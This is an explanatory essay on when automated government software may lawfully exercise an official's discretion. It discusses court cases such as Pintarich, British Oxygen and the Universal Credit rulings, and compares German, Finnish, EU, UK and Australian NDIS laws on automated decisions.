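A court can cancel a decision if nobody used the judgement that the law required an official to use. Suppose the software in the invented benefit scheme refuses a late claim from someone whose papers burned in a house fire, because the fire falls under "other". The claimant doesn't have to persuade a court that the fire was a good reason. It is enough to show that the department went wrong in law when it refused the claim. Four overlapping grounds are available:

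| Ground | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise of discretion | Nobody considered the question | The program checks the date and stops |
| Fettering | A fixed rule left no room for exceptions | The program accepts only the reasons on its menu |
| Wrong decision-maker | Someone without the power decided | A contractor's clerk rejects the reason |
| Relevant circumstances ignored | The decision left out something important | An official decides, but the screen doesn't show the letter about the fire |

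Courts developed all four grounds for reviewing decisions by human officials. Hogan-Doran (2017), an Australian barrister, argues in *Computer says "no"* that people can challenge automated decisions on similar grounds, for instance because the system asked the wrong question or relied on irrelevant material. Overlooked evidence isn't always enough for a challenge to succeed. An Australian court considers how important the material was to the decision, so a missing phone number would hardly matter, but a missing hospital letter could.

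The third ground poses a problem for automated decisions. A minister can't personally decide thousands of cases, so British and Australian courts often accept that officials may act in the minister's name. This principle, known as *Carltona* after a wartime English case, rests on practical necessity, so a department would struggle to rely on it just because software is cheaper. Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia, whom Hogan-Doran quotes, warned against assuming that a power to delegate to people extends to machines. Perry thought authority to use them should be "transparent and express".

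A decision may still be challenged even if the right person signed it. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Po’oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), a person whose visa the minister had cancelled argued that the minister had in effect handed the power to whoever drafted the submission. A claimant could make the same argument about an official who approves a computer's draft without reading the file.

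### When is a policy lawful?

Officials who handle many similar cases need policies, and having one doesn't fetter their discretion. The leading British authority is the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). An Act of 1966 provided that the Board of Trade "may" contribute to the cost of new industrial plant. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but the Board had a rule against paying grants on items costing less than £25. The company argued that a body with a discretion couldn't bind itself with such a rule.

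The judges held that the Board's rule was lawful because the Board had considered the company's arguments carefully. Lord Reid explained that anyone with a statutory discretion must not refuse to listen to an application. But a ministry that has already dealt with a "multitude of similar applications" may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule. He saw no objection to this, provided that the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It doesn't need to hold an oral hearing.

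Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but doubted that the Board should have to consider applications that its policy was bound to defeat. This seemed pointless to him, though people could still ask the Board to change the policy. His doubt makes sense for the £25 limit, because cheap cylinders are much alike, but less sense for late claims, because people claim late for very different reasons.

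Applying Lord Reid's test to software means following what happens to an unusual case. A program that enforced the £25 limit would probably pass if applicants could write to an official who read their letters and had the power to pay anyway. The benefit program fails if it rejects everything marked "other" and the department treats that rejection as final. A sentence in the department's manual allowing exceptions wouldn't help if no exceptional claim could reach anyone able to grant an exception.

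The department can send claims to a person and still fail the test if caseworkers have instructions to reject every reason that isn't on the menu. But software that accepts claims on a published ground and refers the rest to officials with open minds should pass easily, because it never turns away anyone with something new to say.

A harder case is software that refuses claims first and then tells claimants an official will consider any new information they send. Lord Reid's words seem to allow this, and British Oxygen learned of the £25 limit from a letter and then argued about it. But the company had lawyers and a large sum at stake, while a claimant who has just lost a home may not reply to the refusal.

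The 1966 Act gave the Board no guidance about which eligible spending to support, so Lord Reid thought the minister could exclude whole categories of it. A power to accept late claims for "good reason", by contrast, depends on each claimant's reason, so a court could well hold that an official has to look at that reason before the department refuses the claim.

### The tax letter in *Pintarich*

Fettering concerns how someone made a decision, but the dispute in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) was about whether anyone had made a decision at all.

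Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. The Australian Taxation Office has a discretion to cancel, or "remit", such interest, for example if it is satisfied that special circumstances make this fair and reasonable. In November 2014 Pintarich's accountant asked it to remit all the interest.

An official discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. The official noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich recalled the official saying that after he paid, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to show his bank.

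The official typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it called a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The official hadn't read the letter before it went out. The system didn't let him view or change it, according to a tax office statement reported by Accountants Daily. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then refused to remit most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90, though it later cancelled part of that.

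Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to remit the interest, and so couldn't use it again to reach a worse result. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle both tax and interest, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to remit more than $75,000.

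The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and could make people less able to rely on official letters. But they thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, and that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter didn't reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions generally involve a mental process, but not that they always must. One of his examples was a case about beach polo in Western Australia, in which two organisations had applied to use the same beach on the same day. By granting one permit, the council had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal.

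Kerr would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. An authorised official had handled the request and deliberately had a letter sent. Kerr thought the office would plainly have been bound if the official had instead dictated the letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it. He doubted that such mismatches would be rare, because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work.

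The majority's view prevents a faulty template from giving away $300,000 that no official has considered. But it also lets an agency rely on its own mistake against someone who borrowed money because of it. The tax office could instead have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, which Australian law sometimes allows an agency to disregard and make again. Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a contract, or that fairness prevented the office from going back on it. The court refused to consider either argument because he had raised them too late.

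### If nobody decided, what can a claimant challenge?

The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success, according to Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018). Such a refusal isn't a ruling that the majority's test was right, but the tax office has adopted the test. In its formal response to the case, the office took the view that remitting interest requires both a mental process and communication of the result, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. The office also removed the unclear wording from the template.

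Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that a computer working alone never makes a decision. This could make it hard to challenge what the computer did, because the main Australian statute on judicial review applies to "decisions". *Deliberation and automation* uses *Pintarich* to argue for a flexible, modern reading of the word. The majority left some room for this, because they treated their test as a general statement that might not fit every issue and found little help in earlier cases about which decisions a court can review. A court could therefore accept that a computer's refusal is a "decision" for the purpose of hearing a challenge, and then hold that nobody had exercised the official's discretion.

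In the invented scheme, the test would affect claimants differently depending on whether the software accepted or rejected their late claims. If it rejected a claim, the claimant could say that the power to accept it was still unused and ask an official to use it. If it accepted the claim, the claimant would be in a position like Pintarich's. The department might argue a year later that it had never decided to accept the claim and ask for the money back. Its argument would be weaker if officials had agreed in advance on the ground for acceptance, though they would still not have considered that particular claim.

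### What a deeming provision changes

A deeming provision is a clause in a statute that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Section 495A of Australia's *Migration Act*, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and exercise powers under designated parts of migration law, and treats the results as the minister's own.

This largely solves the problem in *Pintarich*. There is a decision even though no person thought about the case, and the law identifies who made it. An applicant can rely on a favourable result and knows whose decision to challenge after an unfavourable one. The objection that the computer had no authority also fails, as long as the program stays within the clause.

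The clause doesn't necessarily make the decision lawful in other respects. If it would be unlawful for the minister to ignore an important document, it is hard to see why the same omission should be lawful when a program's output counts as the minister's decision. The decision may also lack evidence. iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm* reports on a case about Robodebt, an Australian scheme that estimated people's debts automatically. The judge found that the government "could not have been satisfied" that the alleged debt was owed. Treating the computer as the official wouldn't have supplied the missing evidence.

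The clause's effect on fettering is less clear. A government could argue that a legislature that lets a conventional program exercise a discretion must expect it to follow fixed rules, because such a program can't do anything else. The opposing argument is that the clause changes only who decides, so if the statute refers to "good reason", the program must still allow for reasons that nobody listed. The second reading protects claimants better, but under it the clause would be of little use at a discretion point unless the program could refer unusual cases to a person. A legislature can avoid the dispute by stating which powers the computer may exercise and what happens to cases that the program's rules don't fit.

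Perry asked whether, in a partly automated procedure, the steps a computer settles and those an official settles should count as separate decisions. The answer could matter in a case like Pintarich's. His letter came from a system built to print letters, so a clause about computer-made decisions might not have covered it.

### Fixed rules that allow no exceptions

If the law fixes the answer, a program that makes no exceptions is applying the law. A claimant cannot argue that discretion was fettered, because there was none, and has to challenge the rule instead. Two English cases about Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, show how much harder challenging the rule is.

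Universal Credit is recalculated every month from wages that employers report electronically. The computer counts the wages received in each claimant's monthly assessment period, which starts on a date fixed by the original claim. In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), four working single mothers challenged how their wages were counted when their payday fell close to the start of a period.

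Suppose a period starts on the 28th, which is also payday. If the 28th is a Sunday, the employer may pay on Friday the 26th, so the computer counts two salaries in the period that is about to end and none in the next. The benefit then falls sharply one month and rises the next. The claimant can also lose money overall. Parents had a work allowance, which was the amount they could earn each month before the benefit began to fall, but they couldn't carry an unused allowance over to another month. With an allowance of £300 and the 63 per cent reduction rate that then applied, a parent would lose £189 for each unused allowance.

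The High Court had read the regulations as letting the department count a salary in the month to which it belonged. The Court of Appeal held that they didn't allow this, so the computer had applied them correctly. The women still won, because the court found it irrational for the minister to leave the problem unsolved. The problem was arbitrary, affected a group the department could identify, and worked against the benefit's aim of encouraging people to work. The government hadn't shown that the needs of an automated system justified doing nothing. Later that year, the government changed the regulations to let the department move a salary to a different period.

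Sharon Pantellerisco, a single mother, had a similar problem but lost in the Court of Appeal in 2021. A cap on total benefits didn't apply to people who earned at least as much in a month as someone working sixteen hours a week at the minimum wage. She worked those hours at that wage, but her employer paid her every four weeks. At the 2019 rate of £8.21 an hour, four weeks' pay came to about £525, while the monthly threshold was £569. The computer therefore applied the cap in most months, although she would have been exempt if her employer had paid the same annual wage monthly.

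A High Court judge had found this irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It saw the problem in *Johnson* as narrow, with a manageable solution. Changing how the system treated people paid every four weeks raised wider questions about the design of the benefit, and the court gave the government more latitude on those. The government was entitled to value a simple calculation that a computer could carry out for millions of people, even though it produced some hard cases.

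The distinction is defensible, but Pantellerisco's result was just as odd as those in *Johnson*. The distinction also means that an agency's case for keeping a rigid rule may become stronger as its computer system becomes harder to change. A court that accepts this argument should want evidence that the system is hard to change, since the government chose it.

If a law gives officials a discretion, a claimant can win by showing that nobody was willing to consider an exception. But in *Johnson* and *Pantellerisco*, the claimants had to show that no reasonable minister would have kept the rule as it was. A legislature that replaces "good reason" with a fixed list therefore makes the decision easier to automate and much harder to challenge.

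### Settling common questions in advance

An agency can sometimes use a fixed rule for part of a decision and decide the rest case by case. The US Supreme Court approved this in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, had applied for disability benefits. She couldn't return to her old job, so the agency had to decide whether she could do other work that existed in the national economy.

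Vocational experts used to testify at individual hearings about whether enough suitable jobs existed for the claimant. In 1978 the agency replaced much of their testimony with a published table. An official, usually a judge employed by the agency, first assesses the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. The table then shows whether enough suitable jobs exist for someone with that combination. Campbell could do light work, so according to the table she wasn't disabled.

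An appeals court ruled that the agency should have named particular jobs that Campbell could do. The Supreme Court disagreed. Although the statute required individual hearings, the agency could settle a question by general rule if the answer didn't depend on anything unique to the claimant. It could settle the number of light jobs in the country this way, but it still had to assess Campbell's own abilities from the evidence. Claimants could also argue that the table didn't fit their circumstances.

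A similar split works well in software. Once an official has made the individual assessment, the software can look up the result deterministically. In the invented scheme, the department could use a general rule to decide whether postal strikes had delayed letters in a particular week, since the answer would be the same for everyone in the area. It couldn't use one to decide whether a claimant who spent three weeks in hospital had a good reason for filing late.

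*Heckler* allows a firmer rule than *British Oxygen*, partly because its table was a binding regulation that the agency had power to make, whereas the £25 limit in *British Oxygen* was only a policy on using a discretion. A threshold that a programmer adds to a form has less legal authority than either, even if it looks just as definite on the screen.

### A fresh decision, perhaps with the same result

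When a court finds that an official didn't properly exercise a discretion, it usually cancels the decision and orders a new one. In *Lucas v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), for example, a tribunal had upheld a refusal to restore a cancelled visa. The Federal Court of Australia cancelled the tribunal's decision and ordered it to decide the case again "according to law", but didn't restore the visa.

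Courts can send a decision back when an official skips a required question. In August 2025 a delegate of Australia's information commissioner declined to investigate a privacy complaint on the ground that another body could deal with it. The delegate hadn't first considered whether that body was an appropriate scheme for the complaint. The commissioner admitted the error, and the court sent the complaint back for a fresh decision, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court returns complaint to information commissioner due to procedural unfairness*.

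Courts usually don't make the choice themselves, because the law gives it to an official and a judge would also be the wrong decision-maker. The main exception is when only one outcome would be lawful. A court may also refuse to order a new decision if the error couldn't have made a difference.

The new decision can therefore be the same as the old one. In *Padfield*, a 1968 British case, milk producers complained about a minister who had refused to send their complaint to an investigating committee. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* explains that the House of Lords ordered him to reconsider. The committee then investigated the complaint and agreed with the producers, but the minister declined to act on its report. Similarly, an official could properly consider the reason given by the claimant who filed on day 41 and lawfully refuse the claim again.

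An appeal on the merits can do more for a claimant, because the tribunal then makes the choice itself, but not every discretion comes with one. According to the Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026), Australian taxpayers can't get a review on the merits of a decision about remitting interest, the same discretion as in *Pintarich*. The Ombudsman found that the tax office had rejected some deserving requests and approved others that it should have declined. If an official has considered a request lawfully, a court can't change the result just because another answer would have been fairer.

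A court order also does little by itself for other people whose claims the same program rejected. If the software rejected 500 late claims marked "other" and one claimant wins, the remaining 499 refusals are probably unlawful too. But as Kerr pointed out in *Pintarich*, many invalid decisions still have practical effect until a court sets them aside. Few people will go to court over a few weeks' benefit, and some will have missed the deadline. The department would have to reopen the cases itself, which it can do only if it recorded what each claimant selected from the menu.

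## Which laws forbid or allow computers to exercise discretion?

A legislature can decide in advance whether a computer may replace an official's judgement, while a court usually sees an automated decision only after something has gone wrong. Some laws forbid fully automating any decision that involves discretion. Data-protection laws mostly depend on how much a decision affects someone and whether a person took part in it, rather than on whether it involves discretion. In August 2026, Australia passed a law that lets computers decide discretion points in its disability insurance scheme by following published rules.

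Suppose the software in the invented benefit scheme refuses a late claim before any official has considered the reason for the delay. If each of these laws applied to the scheme, the answers would be:

| Law | Could the software refuse the late claim alone? |
|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | No, because accepting a late claim is a discretion |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Not until an official has assessed the reason |
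| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards |
| UK, 2025 Act | Yes, with safeguards, but on stricter terms if it uses health data |
| Australia, 2026 disability insurance amendments | Only if published rules say that such a reason always fails |

"Yes" means only that this particular law doesn't prevent the refusal. A court could still find that the department had fettered its discretion.

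### Germany's bar

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a computer may issue a decision entirely by itself only if a legal provision authorises the automation and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* (the choice of a legal consequence) nor a margin of assessment (a judgement about whether a law's condition is met that courts review only lightly). A regulation that authorises automation therefore doesn't allow an agency to automate discretion. The German parliament could still allow this in a particular field, because a more specific federal law can override section 35a.

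The ban is easy to understand, but it applies to easy cases as well as hard ones. A claimant who spent the whole 28 days in hospital would have to wait for an official, even if no official would refuse such a claim.

Covilla reports several criticisms by legal scholars. One is that the bar rules out automation even where it could help to analyse complicated facts. This is not a strong objection, since section 35a covers only fully automated decisions, so software can still analyse the facts for an official who then decides. Another is that the law already accepts some decisions that nobody makes, as when an authority's silence counts as consent. But in those cases the legislature has chosen the result, and anyone can read it in the statute.

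A more serious criticism is that German courts recognise a margin of assessment in very few cases. They review in full whether a trader is "unreliable", so section 35a, read literally, would let a regulation assign that decision to a computer.

The bar also doesn't cover tax assessments or most social benefits, which have their own German procedural codes. Those codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The benefits code also requires agencies to consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. A claimant whose papers burned would have to rely on this duty instead of section 35a.

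### Finland, Estonia and Spain

Finland added general rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The computer must follow rules that people have written in advance based on the law.

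This is close to Germany's limit, but it fits mixed procedures better. In the invented scheme, an official could decide that a house fire was a good reason for a late claim, and the software could then check residence, calculate the payment and issue the decision. The Finnish rule also depends heavily on the authority's advance assessment. If the authority wrongly concludes that a step needs no individual consideration, the software will settle that step for everyone, as it would if a programmer had overlooked the need for discretion.

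By contrast, a draft amendment to Estonia's administrative procedure law would have let expert systems, which follow rules written by people, make discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would have set out the alternatives the system could consider. Covilla still described this as a proposal in 2024. Some critics thought it too cautious because it left out machine learning. It also failed to provide for cases where human judgement is essential, which is a more serious problem for claimants. A list of alternatives helps only people whose cases fit one of them, so the system also needs a way to refer everyone else to an official.

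Spain's main law on automated administrative action doesn't mention discretion. Covilla concludes that Spanish agencies can therefore automate discretionary decisions, although the government's non-binding Digital Rights Charter calls for statutory authority and specific safeguards. Spanish scholars disagree about whether such automation should be allowed. The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid automating discretionary decisions, but it requires safeguards such as human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk.

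Covilla infers from these examples that legal systems generally want to allow AI in discretionary decisions under some control. That may be true of the EU, which debated AI at length before it legislated. The inference is weaker for a law like Spain's, because the legislators may not have considered the question. An agency that relies on a law's silence still has to show that a machine can lawfully exercise the official's power.

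### The EU's Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, which is the exception government agencies mostly need.

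This test does not depend on whether the decision takes judgement. Article 22 applies if software refuses a claim because the register shows a foreign address, even though that step is deterministic. It doesn't apply if an official exercises discretion by properly considering a late claim and then refusing it. A national law that satisfied the exception could authorise the software to make both refusals.

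The EU's Court of Justice widened the meaning of an automated decision in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

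The same reasoning could apply to a department whose officials nearly always approve the software's recommendation. The recommendation might then count as the automated decision, even if an official signs the letter. But the judgment doesn't reserve any kind of decision for people. Covilla reads it as permitting automated processes that involve discretion if there are safeguards such as transparency and human intervention on request.

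The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from their negotiations appeared to drop the change.

The EU governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They could not begin negotiating with the European Parliament until it had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 was still the law at that point.

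### The UK's switch to safeguards

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

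A decision is automated under the Act if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. They could require an official to read the file, or accept much less.

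The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no *opportunity* for a person to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside that rule if an official could reject the computer's answer, even if the official never looks at it.

The Act is stricter about sensitive information such as health data, so two decisions that require equal judgement can face different rules. Suppose the UK ran the invented benefit scheme and two people claimed late, one because of a hospital stay and the other because of a house fire. Deciding whether to excuse the delay takes as much judgement in one case as in the other. But the first decision would use health data. The software could make it alone only if the claimant had explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if the law required or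 authorised the decision and a substantial public interest justified using the data. The second decision would probably use no sensitive data, so the ordinary safeguards would be enough.

While the Act was going through Parliament, the British legal charity Public Law Project objected that it removed people's right to meaningful human involvement when computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was used. The charity also thought the government was missing a chance to clarify the safeguards. A right to human intervention after a refusal is weaker than a right to have an official decide in the first place, because some claimants will never ask for it.

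But restoring Article 22 wouldn't specifically protect discretion points. Summers, in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, agrees that the Act weakened people's protection but opposes simply bringing the article back. Summers argues that the amount of human involvement should depend on how much empathy, judgement or discretion a decision requires, and that this calls for a new public law for automated government. A department could then let software refuse non-residents while an official considered every reason for a late claim.

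The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, is likely to provide more detail on the current rules. It began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and regulations that took effect in May require it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in 2026 (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026).

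### Australia's change of approach

Australia began with advice closer to Germany's rule. The Administrative Review Council's 2004 report on automated assistance included the principle that expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion. They could help an official exercise it, as long as they didn't steer the official towards a particular result. The report had no legal force, but the Attorney-General's Department still listed it as a source two decades later in its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

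Parliament kept passing laws that let computers make decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), covered 23 agencies with such powers, in fields including social services, migration, biosecurity and veterans' entitlements. Many of these laws use a deeming provision like the one in the *Migration Act*, which avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where a letter was sent but no decision had been made. But a deeming provision alone doesn't specify what the program should do when it reaches a discretion point.

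The November 2025 drafting note by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tried to fill this gap. It warned that the risks of automation generally rise with the amount of human cognition a decision requires, but it didn't rule out automating discretion with the help of written procedures on what officials "would always" decide. The note also recommended that legislation should:

- list the provisions under which the computer may act
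- make a senior person take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a person could validly make
- require the agency to tell people that a computer decided their case
- let the person responsible replace a decision that isn't "the correct or preferable one".

It also suggested that agencies consider reserving some functions for people, such as reviewing other decisions. Otherwise, a computer could reject someone's challenge to another computer's refusal.

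Four months later, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) replaced most of this detail with an instruction to consult the Attorney-General's Department. The new version keeps the examples of discretionary decisions and the warning about fettering, but it no longer describes what the safeguards should be, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a bill against them.

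### What the disability insurance law allows

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth of the scheme's costs and reduce fraud. The bill also allowed the agency that runs the scheme to automate decisions. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the resulting law, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), as Act No. 66 of 2026, dated 20 August.

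The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the fullest official account of the automation rules, but the government issued it before the Senate made its last changes. Those changes mostly concerned fraud, eligibility and funding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of them, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no changes to the automation rules.

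Under these rules, the agency's chief executive may arrange for computer programs to make an "evaluative determination". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone has met a requirement. These are three of the main ways a law can leave an outcome open. The program's decisions count as the chief executive's.

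Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish a "standard operating procedure instrument" that sets out circumstances in which the chief executive is satisfied that the determination must always go a particular way. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. In the memorandum's example, the answer is always "yes" if circumstance A, B, C or D exists and always "no" if E, F, G or H exists. If none of these exists, the program refers the case to a person.

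A participant might claim for low-cost equipment, such as a shower stool. The program might approve the claim automatically if the stool costs less than a set amount, appears on a list of approved items and is consistent with the participant's plan. If the stool costs $20 over the limit, an official considers the claim, whereas the benefit software rejected every reason it didn't recognise.

Some of these determinations require no judgement in practice. The agency can pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it meets certain requirements, including that the right person made it in time. The law classifies this step as an evaluative determination because being satisfied is a state of mind. But when the dates are undisputed, only one conclusion is possible, as with the count of days abroad in the British naturalisation rules, so automating the step removes no real choice.

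The law initially covers four sections of the scheme's main Act. Three concern claims, payments and maximum prices. The fourth, section 33, sets out what a participant's plan of the existing type must include. The government said it wanted computers to group supports under one part of section 33, but the law lists the whole section. A minister can add other provisions by an instrument that Parliament can disallow. If an added provision involves an evaluative determination, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is appropriate.

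### The government's reasons

The government's main argument is that the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, already with a good deal of help from computers, and couldn't process them by hand. Express legal authority protects these payments from the argument that no authorised person made a decision. The government also expects automation to make decisions more consistent, for example when supports are sorted into groups.

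These are good reasons to automate deadlines, price limits and totals. They would justify automating a real evaluation only if the published circumstances settle its outcome. According to the memorandum, the law won't allow "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances" to be automated, because those cases will go to a person. So the protection depends largely on what the chief executive puts in the instrument.

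The government added several safeguards, most of which resemble those in the 2025 drafting note:

| Safeguard | Its limit |
|---|---|
| The agency publishes each procedure seven days before the chief executive makes it | The rules describe no duty to invite comments |
| The chief executive takes all reasonable steps to ensure valid decisions | A failure to do so doesn't invalidate a decision |
| Decision notices say that a computer decided | This applies only where the law already requires a notice |
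| The chief executive can replace a wrong decision | The chief executive can't delegate powers relating to automation |
| The annual report describes the kinds of decision that were wrong or replaced | It need not say how many there were |

The ban on delegation is meant to keep responsibility at the top of the agency. Read literally, it also means that only the chief executive can use the override. If one in 10,000 of the 660,000 daily claims led to a wrong result, the chief executive would have 66 decisions to replace every day. Staff could prepare the paperwork, but one person would be unlikely to give each case much thought. Other people can still correct some mistakes through ordinary rights of review, but the law doesn't create a right of review where none existed.

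The clauses that protect decisions from being invalid cover only failures to take reasonable steps and failures to tell people about the computer. The memorandum describes no similar clause for a program that makes an evaluative determination outside the published procedure. A participant could argue that such a decision had no legal authority, and the government accepts that people can still go to court.

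### Objections to automating NDIS discretion

Barlow reported in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that the bill would extend automation from administrative calculations to discretionary decisions for the first time. Older laws such as section 495A of the *Migration Act* already let computers "exercise powers" without clearly excluding discretionary ones. By contrast, the NDIS law explicitly names discretion, evaluation and states of mind. It also requires the agency to publish the rules a program will follow, which makes it in some ways more protective than a bare deeming provision.

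This design depends heavily on the word "always", but the memorandum's explanation of the equipment example refers to how a person would "ordinarily" decide straightforward cases. A chief executive who treated the two words as equivalent would be making a new policy, and might believe that it only described existing practice.

Rules that always produce a "no" are more worrying, because the program can refuse a participant who has an unusual explanation that the chief executive never considered. The participant could seek a review or make a complaint, but the refusal would still be hard to reconcile with Lord Reid's test in *British Oxygen*. The agency could avoid most of this risk by publishing only positive rules for steps that need a real evaluation.

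Parliament has less control over the operating procedures than over which sections the agency may automate. It can disallow a minister's instrument that adds a section, but not the procedures, which are "notifiable" instruments that the agency only has to register. Yet the procedures contain the rules used to decide people's claims, and a small change to one of them could matter more to participants than adding a whole section.

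In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Ross Joyce, who runs the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, said its members feared how standardised assessments and automated decisions would affect people's access to support. The independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government was introducing automated tools to determine who was eligible for the NDIS and how much support they got.

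The August law's initial list of sections under which computers can make decisions leaves out those on eligibility, where the government was considering computers only for the age and residence requirements. It also leaves out the new system for setting participants' budgets, due to start in April 2027, because the planning process wasn't ready. The minister can add these sections later, so the critics' concern is reasonable, although some of their descriptions include things the law doesn't yet allow.

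The new budgets could reduce discretion with little use of the automation rules. A person will assess each participant's needs, and a method set by regulation will turn the results into an amount of money. The method may include formulas and caps, and may produce less for a support than the support costs. Once the assessment is complete, a computer applying such a formula has nothing to evaluate. A participant who thought the formula unfair would face the same difficulty as the claimants in the Universal Credit cases, who had to challenge the rule itself.

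### A single standard for the whole government

The NDIS rules apply to one scheme. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission, which investigated Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor it. The government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), but by September 2026 there was still no framework.

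Chaney introduced her own bill that month, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would set one mandatory standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions, people would get a fast right of review, and high-risk decisions would need human oversight and an override. Chaney argued that without a common standard, the government fixes one broken system at a time, as it had just done with a separate override bill for aged care.

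Chaney supports automating routine, rule-based decisions, which would let public servants spend more time on cases that need judgement and empathy. She bases her case for mandatory rules partly on a survey of more than 760 people in her constituency, nearly 80 per cent of whom wanted such rules. However, people who answer an MP's survey may not be typical even of her constituency.

Human oversight of high-risk decisions would cover many discretion points, but it could leave out those where little money is at stake, such as whether to excuse a claim that is two days late. A law meant to protect discretion would also have to cover these decisions.

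For the government's planned framework, by contrast, the department was developing standard provisions that another Act or instrument would have to activate, according to the 2025 drafting note. These provisions could give every new scheme the same safeguards without drafters having to rewrite them each time. But they wouldn't automatically apply to laws that already let agencies automate decisions. Parliament or a minister would have to apply them to each law, and the agencies with the weakest safeguards might be the last to ask.

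In July 2026 the government announced further work under the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, promised transparency and a code of practice across the public service. According to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, he wanted to ensure there was "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making".

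A deeming provision could formally satisfy that promise. The chief executive of the NDIS agency is legally responsible for every claim its programs refuse, including those nobody at the agency has read. To protect a discretion point, the framework would also have to require someone with the power to decide a claim to consider it before the computer refuses it.

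## What happened when two Australian systems left out human judgement?

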